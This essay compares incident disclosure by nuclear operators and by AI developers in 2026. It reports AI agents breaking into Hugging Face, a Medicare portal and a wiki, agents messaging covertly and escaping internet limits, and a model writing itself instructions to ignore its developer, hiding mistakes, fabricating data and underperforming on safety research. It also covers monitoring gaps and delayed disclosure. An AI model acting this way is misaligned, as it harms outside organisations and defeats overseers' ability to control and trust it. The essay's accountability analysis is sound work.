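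A telephone line does not ensure that an operator reports candidly. Relying on what Metropolitan Edison had told the state, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, said that morning that everything was under control. In the afternoon he told reporters that the company had given conflicting information. Shortly before 2 p.m., burning hydrogen had sharply raised the pressure in the reactor building, a sign that the fuel was badly damaged. Senior NRC officials learned of the pressure rise only about two days later.

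Investigators disagreed about whether the managers had hidden anything. The NRC's inquiry concluded in 1981 that they had not intentionally withheld information. That same year, the staff of a congressional committee concluded that the managers had made the accident sound less serious than they themselves believed it was. The dispute matters less today because operators must report anything they do not understand, so even confused managers have to pass on a strange reading.

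An earlier deception at the same plant is much clearer. The technical specifications limited unexplained leaks of cooling water to one gallon a minute. If a test showed more, the operators had to reduce the leak within hours or begin shutting down the reactor. In the months before the accident, staff threw away bad results and manipulated tests to get acceptable ones. Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, revealed the practice. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others. It paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million into a fund for emergency planning.

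### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, came much closer to an accident in 2002 than its regulator, the NRC, realised. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through its reactor's lid, the NRC asked similar plants how thoroughly they had inspected theirs. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect again by the end of the year.

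FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. Its letters to the NRC overstated what earlier inspections had covered and did not make clear that boric acid deposits had hidden parts of the lid. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant but settled for a shutdown in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision.

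In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot.

The NRC had inspectors at the plant throughout. The plant's records included a photograph from 2000 of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC should have identified the corrosion. The hole was found because the NRC had insisted on an inspection of the tubes, though it then agreed to a delay.

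FirstEnergy paid the NRC a fine of $5.45 million. In 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The shutdown lasted two years and cost about $600 million. If managers had known about the hole and compared only these figures, hiding it would have seemed cheaper unless the chance of exposure was above about 95 percent ($600 million / $633.45 million). But they apparently didn't know how bad the damage was. By misleading the NRC, they probably stood to gain just a few more months of uninterrupted operation.

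Criminal law can make up for small corporate fines, because a manager may fear a personal conviction more than a loss to shareholders. Juries convicted two Davis-Besse employees, a manager and an engineer, of misleading the NRC. Both received probation and smaller penalties instead of prison time. A jury acquitted a contractor, and no senior executive stood trial.

### TEPCO's falsified inspections

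In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government that staff had concealed cracks in a steam dryer at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1989. Officials gave TEPCO information that identified him, and took two years to make the case public.

On 29 August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspections and repairs at three TEPCO plants. The company's chairman and president resigned. By April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were out of service for inspections. TEPCO had also falsified airtightness tests of the building around one reactor by pumping in compressed air to disguise a leak.

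The limits themselves are part of the explanation. Japan expected operating plants to meet the standards for new equipment and had no accepted method for judging whether a reactor could run safely with a small crack. Engineers who thought a crack was harmless therefore had to choose between a long shutdown and not reporting it. American engineers could ask for a temporary exception or propose a change to the licence. Japan introduced rules for assessing cracks in 2003.

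A lawful way to relax a limit can therefore make it easier for operators to be honest. But it isn't enough, because FirstEnergy misled the NRC even though it had these options, and no reasonable rule would have excused TEPCO's faked pressure tests.

The scandal did not expose everything TEPCO had hidden. In 2007, after the government ordered power companies to search their records, TEPCO disclosed that a nuclear chain reaction had started by accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978 and lasted more than seven hours. The company had kept this secret for 28 years. The managers who disclosed it were not the ones who had hidden it, as was also true of the secret American bomb tests.

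### The word TEPCO avoided at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power at Fukushima Daiichi. A 1999 Japanese law, passed after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant, required the operator, TEPCO, to notify the authorities promptly of such an emergency. TEPCO sent its first notice at 3:42 p.m., within minutes of losing power. About an hour later it reported that it could not confirm water was reaching two of the reactors. The government declared a nuclear emergency that evening.

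Up to this point, the legal duty worked. The loss of power was obvious to everyone at the plant, TEPCO could blame it on the tsunami, and the company urgently needed help.

The next decision, whether to declare a core meltdown, was harder. TEPCO's emergency manual stated that staff should declare one once damage to a reactor's fuel exceeded 5 percent. People who design disclosure promises usually recommend precise triggers like this. On 14 March staff used radiation readings to estimate the damage in two reactors, and they estimated it for a third the next day.

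| Reactor | TEPCO's estimate of fuel damage, as later corrected | Date of estimate | TEPCO acknowledged a meltdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | 55% | 14 March | 12 May, after 59 days |
| Unit 2 | 35% | 15 March | 24 May, after 70 days |
| Unit 3 | 30% | 14 March | 24 May, after 71 days |

The lowest estimate was six times the level in the manual. TEPCO did not keep its estimates of fuel damage secret, and newspapers reported them within days. But the company spoke of "core damage" instead of a meltdown. Damaged fuel rods have not necessarily melted, so the milder term was not simply false. The manual was meant to settle that question, but very few people outside TEPCO could have known what it said.

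Officials were also avoiding the word "meltdown". On 12 March a spokesman for Japan's nuclear regulator, Koichiro Nakamura, had said that one might be under way. The regulator soon replaced him at its briefings.

For years afterwards, TEPCO maintained that it had lacked a clear definition of a meltdown. Niigata Prefecture kept asking about this, and TEPCO could not easily ignore the questions because it wanted to restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant there and in practice needed the governor's consent. In February 2016, TEPCO announced that it had found the 5 percent criterion in its own manual.

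That June, a panel of lawyers appointed by TEPCO reported that the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, had given an instruction not to use the term "core meltdown". While his vice-president, Sakae Muto, was speaking at a press conference on the evening of 14 March, a member of the public relations staff passed Muto a note and whispered that the prime minister's office did not want him to use the term.

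The panel was much less certain why Shimizu had done this. It inferred that he believed the prime minister's office had asked him to be careful about acknowledging a meltdown. The day before, the office had reprimanded him because TEPCO had released a photograph of a damaged reactor building without telling it first. Shimizu told the panel that he did not remember the details. The panel could not identify anyone who had given him an order. It had not interviewed Prime Minister Naoto Kan or his chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, who both denied giving one. A later joint inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata found no order from the prime minister's office and attributed the instruction to Shimizu himself.

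There is therefore strong evidence that Shimizu gave the instruction, but only weak evidence that the government asked for it. Even if Shimizu only guessed what the government wanted, the case shows a risk of reporting to authorities before the public, because an operator that depends on a government for help, money and permission may stay silent to please it. Naomi Hirose, TEPCO's president in 2016, accepted that the company's conduct amounted to a cover-up.

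The delay probably did not change the main evacuation. The government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, two days before TEPCO's first estimates. But on 15 March the government told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. Families there might have decided differently about whether to trust that advice if TEPCO had announced three meltdowns.

The company had a lot to lose. Its share price collapsed within weeks, and in 2012 the government took control of it in return for about 1 trillion yen. These losses came mostly from the accident itself, so it is hard to say how much more the company would have lost by using the word "meltdown". But in mid-March, Shimizu could not have known that the company would survive.

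### Routine reports and reports that could ruin the operator

The cases divide fairly clearly according to what the operator stood to lose.

| What the operator had to report | What honesty could cost | What the operator did | How the full facts emerged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency shutdown of an American reactor, 2003 | Probably little | Reported it in time for the next day's list | The operator's notice |
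| Need for more repair time, United States | Less than staying silent | Asked the NRC first | The NRC's published letters |
| Leaks at Three Mile Island, 1978–79 | A shutdown | Falsified tests | A former employee |
| Poor inspections at Davis-Besse, 2001 | An early shutdown | Misled the NRC | An inspection that the NRC demanded |
| Cracks at TEPCO's plants, before 2002 | Long shutdowns | Falsified records | A contractor's former employee |
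| Loss of power at Fukushima, 2011 | Little more than the disaster itself | Reported it within minutes | TEPCO's notice |
| Meltdowns at Fukushima, 2011 | Possibly the company | Published figures but avoided the word | TEPCO's later analysis and Niigata's questions |

This supports the sceptics' claim that operators fail to disclose when disclosure would harm them most, although the table includes only failures that became known. The middle rows also show that operators can hide something even when they don't face ruin, as FirstEnergy and the engineers at TEPCO did to avoid an expensive shutdown.

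The rules require American operators to report so many ordinary events that a missing report can stand out, and inspectors can compare the published account with what they see at the plant. Voluntary promises rarely make this possible. Operators also report many events that neighbours would never notice and that the public has no other practical way to learn about, such as a safety system that would not have worked if needed.

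Resident inspectors help most when someone gives them a reason to look. They can check whether a generator is broken, but at Davis-Besse they did not recognise what the deposits meant. At Fukushima, Japan's inspectors left the site on 12 March, returned the next day and left again on the 14th. The system that should have sent the plant's readings to the government had also stopped working, so the authorities had to rely on TEPCO when they most needed independent information.

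The threat of prosecution did not bring out the facts in any of these cases. Criminal liability gave investigators the power to compel evidence, but only after someone had exposed a falsehood. It may also have deterred other managers. It is less effective against wording like TEPCO's, because prosecutors can charge a manager who lies about a test more easily than one who publishes a correct figure under a milder name.

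Plant workers exposed two of the deceptions, both times after leaving their jobs. Sugaoka's experience shows how easily a regulator can waste such a report or discourage the next one. A much simpler measure might have helped at Fukushima. If TEPCO had published its 5 percent criterion for a meltdown before the accident, any journalist who had its estimates in March 2011 could have asked why it was not calling the damage a meltdown.

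## Have AI developers disclosed incidents when it was costly?

In 2026, AI developers had more freedom than reactor operators to decide whether to disclose incidents, because few of their incidents met the new laws' narrow criteria for mandatory disclosure. They still published many damaging facts. But outsiders were the first to reveal several of the most embarrassing incidents, and in at least one of those cases the developer had known for weeks.

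| Event | When the developer knew | When the affected party was told | When the public was told | Who made it public first | Safeguards deliberately reduced for testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, spring | Some weeks before September | Unclear | 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, on 4 September | Unclear |
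| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | Unclear |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear, but the tests were misconfigured |
| Meta's incident, some months before its report | Unclear | Unclear | August | Apparently Meta | Unclear |
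| Google's incident, May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press | Unclear |
| OpenAI's model reaches the internet during training, 20 September | 20 September | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI | Apparently not, and monitoring was running |

### How OpenAI came to announce the Hugging Face breach

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to OpenAI's technical report.

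On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their own tests, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents had probably played a role, and it told the public on 21 July.

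OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, but by then it had little to gain from silence. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so exposure was presumably almost certain.

OpenAI's later publications are more informative. On 24 July, as executives at other AI companies pressed for details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face published its own technical account first, and Fortune (2026) covered it on 29 July. OpenAI gave a presentation at a security conference on 5 August and published its 37-page report on 26 August. The report describes a series of warnings that OpenAI staff had seen.

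| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Agents sending each other messages and using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a cyber test | Decided that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline, told its maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
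| 19 July | Another alert from a cyber test | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI also admitted its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Hugging Face could not have learned either fact from its own records. A company that only wanted to satisfy its critics could have described the break-in and left out what happened in May and June.

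OpenAI may have expected investigators to find the warnings eventually, since the police already had a complaint and many employees knew parts of the story. It also decided how much of its account outsiders could check. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired for information about the earlier warnings.

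The warnings show why it matters whether a promise covers exceedances or only incidents. In late May nobody outside OpenAI had reported any harm, but agents had already crossed a limit OpenAI had set for them. If OpenAI's September deadlines had applied then, and staff had judged the case ready for disclosure on 26 May, OpenAI would have published it by 3 June, more than five weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face might not have prevented the breach, but it would have known whom to ask about it.

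### Safeguards switched off for a test

OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full abilities, and it later described the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT.

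A promise to announce relaxations would probably not have covered this decision, because OpenAI had not changed its requirements for releasing a model. Developers commonly test models without some of their safeguards, and need to, because a safeguard can hide a dangerous ability, but the test itself can be dangerous. If the chemical plant disabled a safety valve to find out how much pressure a vessel could withstand, its neighbours would want to know beforehand, even though the limit for normal operation had not changed.

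OpenAI was not monitoring the model that did most of the damage because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported in August. It has since required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 percent more computing power. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitoring system, it raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

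Better monitoring also helps OpenAI detect more incidents that it could disclose. A company that planned to hide its incidents would have less reason to pay for such monitoring, although OpenAI also has strong reasons to avoid another breach.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

OpenAI's silence about DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, is the clearest case of an AI developer knowing about an incident and choosing not to announce it. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Somebody had deleted pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI did not control.

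The group published its findings on Friday 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on Saturday. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI could reasonably say that this was not a security incident, because writing on an open wiki is much less serious than stealing credentials. The American companies that kept cyber-attacks quiet most often gave a similar reason, that the attack was immaterial. OpenAI's claim that it had already reported similar behaviour is weaker, because the public could not have known that the behaviour had reached someone else's website on this scale.

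The announcement would probably have done OpenAI little harm in August, when it was already publishing worse news about Hugging Face. The lack of any rule requiring staff to publish may therefore explain the silence better than fear of harm does. OpenAI seemed to accept this when it wrote, in a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. It promised a framework in the coming weeks and published one eleven days later.

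OpenAI kept that promise, as it had its promise of a technical report on Hugging Face. Both promises were easy to check because journalists were waiting for a particular document and would have noticed if it never came. Keeping them is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI will announce an incident that nobody is waiting to hear about.

Outsiders also revealed incidents other than the wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

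### Australia's complaint about late notice

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending as part of an internal test. It gained unauthorised access to a portal where the Australian government publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent viewed some non-public files but no personal records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, after complaining to Sam Altman. According to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, he said the company had taken "way too long" and the way it had told the government was unacceptable.

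OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first part of those 84 days. If it identified the breach on 1 August, it took 44 days to do so and then waited another 40. If it identified the breach on 31 August, it waited only 10. Poor detection therefore accounts for at least half of the delay. OpenAI attributed the rest to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

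The message also moved slowly through the Australian government once it arrived. Services Australia, which runs the portal, reported the breach to the country's cyber security centre on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. A promise to notify governments should probably include a deadline and name a person or an emergency line for each government.

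The timing and manner of the notice seem to have angered ministers at least as much as the breach did. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, but he also objected strongly that an agent had acted in a way nobody had asked for. This suggests that disclosing an incident late can harm a developer more than the incident itself, which the argument for disclosure promises needs to be true.

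Australia's security agencies learned of the breach only because OpenAI told them. The government responded with a public rebuke and an inquiry that will consider criminal charges. An AI company that finds a similar breach in another country might conclude that it should report faster, or that it would be safer to say nothing. A government can encourage faster reporting by making clear that it would have treated prompt notice more leniently.

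### Singapore's request and OpenAI's answer

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events as they happened. OpenAI responded on 15 October with a promise from Lehane to give immediate notice, but gave no timeline, The Straits Times reports.

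Lehane also admitted that OpenAI should have been much faster in Australia's case. He said its review covered 50 petabytes of data and used AI systems to pick out material for people to examine. With that much data, the company must expect many false alarms, and a government would not want to receive every one.

Lehane's promise, as worded, might not have helped Australia much. OpenAI had already spent part of August and early September checking its facts, and a promise to disclose only once the company is confident would allow the same delay again. A deadline that began with a reasonable suspicion would have required an earlier, less certain warning. Lehane supported common international standards, set by law or regulation, and OpenAI is working with Australia on formal reporting procedures.

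### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in events dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Nobody outside the company seems to have published the story first. The news was awkward for a company that presents itself as especially careful, so this is one of the better examples of a developer disclosing an incident against its own interest.

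Meta reported an incident of its own in August. The Indian Express reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed one, and that all three companies did so months after the fact. In September, Google reportedly confirmed an incident from May, but only after a press report.

OpenAI's announcement probably helped prompt these later ones. The Hugging Face breach gave every developer a reason to search its own records, and some may have found incidents they had not known about. Disclosure also became less damaging. A company that admitted in June that its model had broken into someone else's systems would have been the only one, but by August it could point to similar admissions by its rivals. Staying silent may also have become riskier, because journalists and researchers now knew what to look for.

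If this is right, the first developer to disclose an incident is hurt the most, and its disclosure makes later disclosures easier. A common reporting duty would remove the disadvantage of going first by requiring all developers to report from the same date.

### OpenAI's deadlines in practice

The six reports that OpenAI released on 16 September could not have broken its deadlines of six and twelve business days, because the deadlines were brand new. But the reports show how much the deadlines differ from OpenAI's earlier practice. The delays below are counted from the event itself, which is the strictest way to count.

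| Case | When it happened | Time until OpenAI published it | Within the deadlines? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models upload files to public websites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | About 11 and 8 months | No |
| Agents upload a shared workbook despite instructions to use local files | April 2026 | About 5 months | No |
| Agents use an internal software store to exchange messages during training | Apparently May 2026 | About 4 months, though OpenAI had described similar messages on 5 August | No |
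| An unreleased model writes itself instructions to ignore its developer | Apparently August 2026 | 16 to 46 days | Only if it happened at the very end of August and needed a minor investigation |
| A model conceals mistakes and invents missing data during training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model looks for exposed access keys and fabricates earnings figures | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
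| A model reaches the internet during training | 20 September 2026 | No more than 5 business days | Yes |

If the count starts only when the safety team assigns a case to a track, OpenAI might have met the deadlines in all of these cases. A reader can't tell without the internal dates.

The six reports contain some embarrassing material. The unreleased model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

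None of the six reports concerned the breach of the Medicare portal, which OpenAI had known about since August and had told Australia about six days earlier. Sceptics predict this pattern, in which a company publishes milder cases and holds back a serious one. OpenAI had a respectable reason to wait, because the Australian government had not yet had its technical briefing and attackers might have used the details. But OpenAI could have published a short account without naming the country, as it says it does when an affected organisation prefers to stay anonymous.

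No deadline would have applied to the Medicare breach if it had gone on the track for larger investigations, as cases that involve a third party normally do. Otherwise, its disclosure would also have missed both deadlines. Even if OpenAI identified the breach as late as 31 August, the twelve business days would have ended on 17 September, and the public heard about it from Albanese on 23 September.

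OpenAI handled the training incident of 20 September much better. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI had reported the incident by Friday 25 September, five business days after it happened, which met the shorter deadline even by the strictest count.

Announcing the incident was also damaging to OpenAI. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company stopped the training run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Few outsiders could have discovered the incident on their own, because it happened inside a training run. A test of a disclosure promise requires a damaging announcement that nobody else was likely to make, and this case comes close.

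But OpenAI could hardly have hidden a pause of that size from its staff and customers for long, and would have had to give them some explanation. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to earlier incidents involving American government websites. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, two days after Albanese's announcement. It might have reported the incident promptly even if it had never promised to.

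By early November OpenAI had published another damaging report, saying that Astra worked less effectively on tasks that looked like safety research. Its researchers had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched tasks, and it completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as improving AI abilities, according to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

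When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. Marcus Williams, one of the people involved, wrote that they had no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and that the model may simply have treated the tasks as suspicious and avoided refusing them openly.

OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, so the company could easily have left it unpublished. But customers were already using Astra, and outside researchers had been looking for this problem, so they might have found it too. The report doesn't include the date on which staff first flagged the behaviour, so readers can't check whether OpenAI met the deadlines. They could if OpenAI added that date to every report.

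### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which led to a dispute over whether the company had exceeded one of its own safety limits. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. These safeguards are meant to keep a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

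OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. On this reading, that condition was not met, so OpenAI had neither exceeded nor relaxed a limit and had nothing to announce.

OpenAI weakened its case by conceding that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous at all.

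In its favour, OpenAI stated its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so critics could challenge the decision within days. A company that wanted to relax a limit in secret would not have published its interpretation.

The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI settled the meaning of an unclear rule when the stricter meaning would probably have delayed a product. OpenAI may have sincerely remembered the rule's intended meaning, but outsiders cannot confirm that. The same interpretation would have been much more convincing if OpenAI had clarified the framework a few weeks earlier, before it knew how the model would score.

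When a reactor operator and its regulator disagree about a rule, as they did over the two failed cooling pumps, the regulator's view normally prevails. California's attorney general could play a similar role, since state law now requires OpenAI to follow its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public therefore doesn't know whether anyone with authority has examined the question.

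### Incidents that only the developer could reveal

People who trust disclosure promises can cite a good deal of evidence from 2026. OpenAI described the warnings it missed, published its six reports and revealed how Astra behaved on safety research, apparently without any legal requirement to do so. It also told Australia about a breach that nobody there had noticed. Anthropic's July announcement is another example.

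Sceptics can reply that Hugging Face, the Nightingale Collective and the press disclosed some of the worst incidents before the developers did. This criticism is weaker for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did not know about its part until four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, so OpenAI had nothing to hide at that point. But OpenAI did know about the wiki incident, and it stayed silent until others published.

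Counting the cases on each side would give a misleading disclosure rate because of how these incidents became known.

| How the incident became known | Outsiders had some trace of it | Only the developer had evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders revealed it first | Hugging Face, the wiki, RubyGems | Cannot happen without a leak |
| The developer revealed it first, to the public or a government | Perhaps some of Anthropic's cases | The Medicare breach, the September training incident and most of the six reports |
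| Nobody has revealed it | Unknown | Unknown |

If only the developer has evidence of an incident, it becomes public only if the developer or a leaker reveals it. The known incidents of this kind will therefore make developers look candid, however many others they hide. Incidents that leave traces outside the company have the opposite problem, because once the company announces one, nobody else can be credited with discovering it. The sample contains only incidents that surfaced, so its size doesn't indicate how many did not.

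Most of the events also took place before any developer had promised to publish incidents by a deadline. Like the early record of the nuclear weapons programmes, they mainly show what happens when disclosure is optional. Only the September training incident clearly tests OpenAI's deadlines. OpenAI met them, but the whole industry was watching, so a year with less attention would be a better test.

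OpenAI's review of its past activity could help fill in the bottom row. The company would have to publish how many cases it found, when staff first saw each one, and whether they had considered telling anyone at the time, which it could do without naming any victims.
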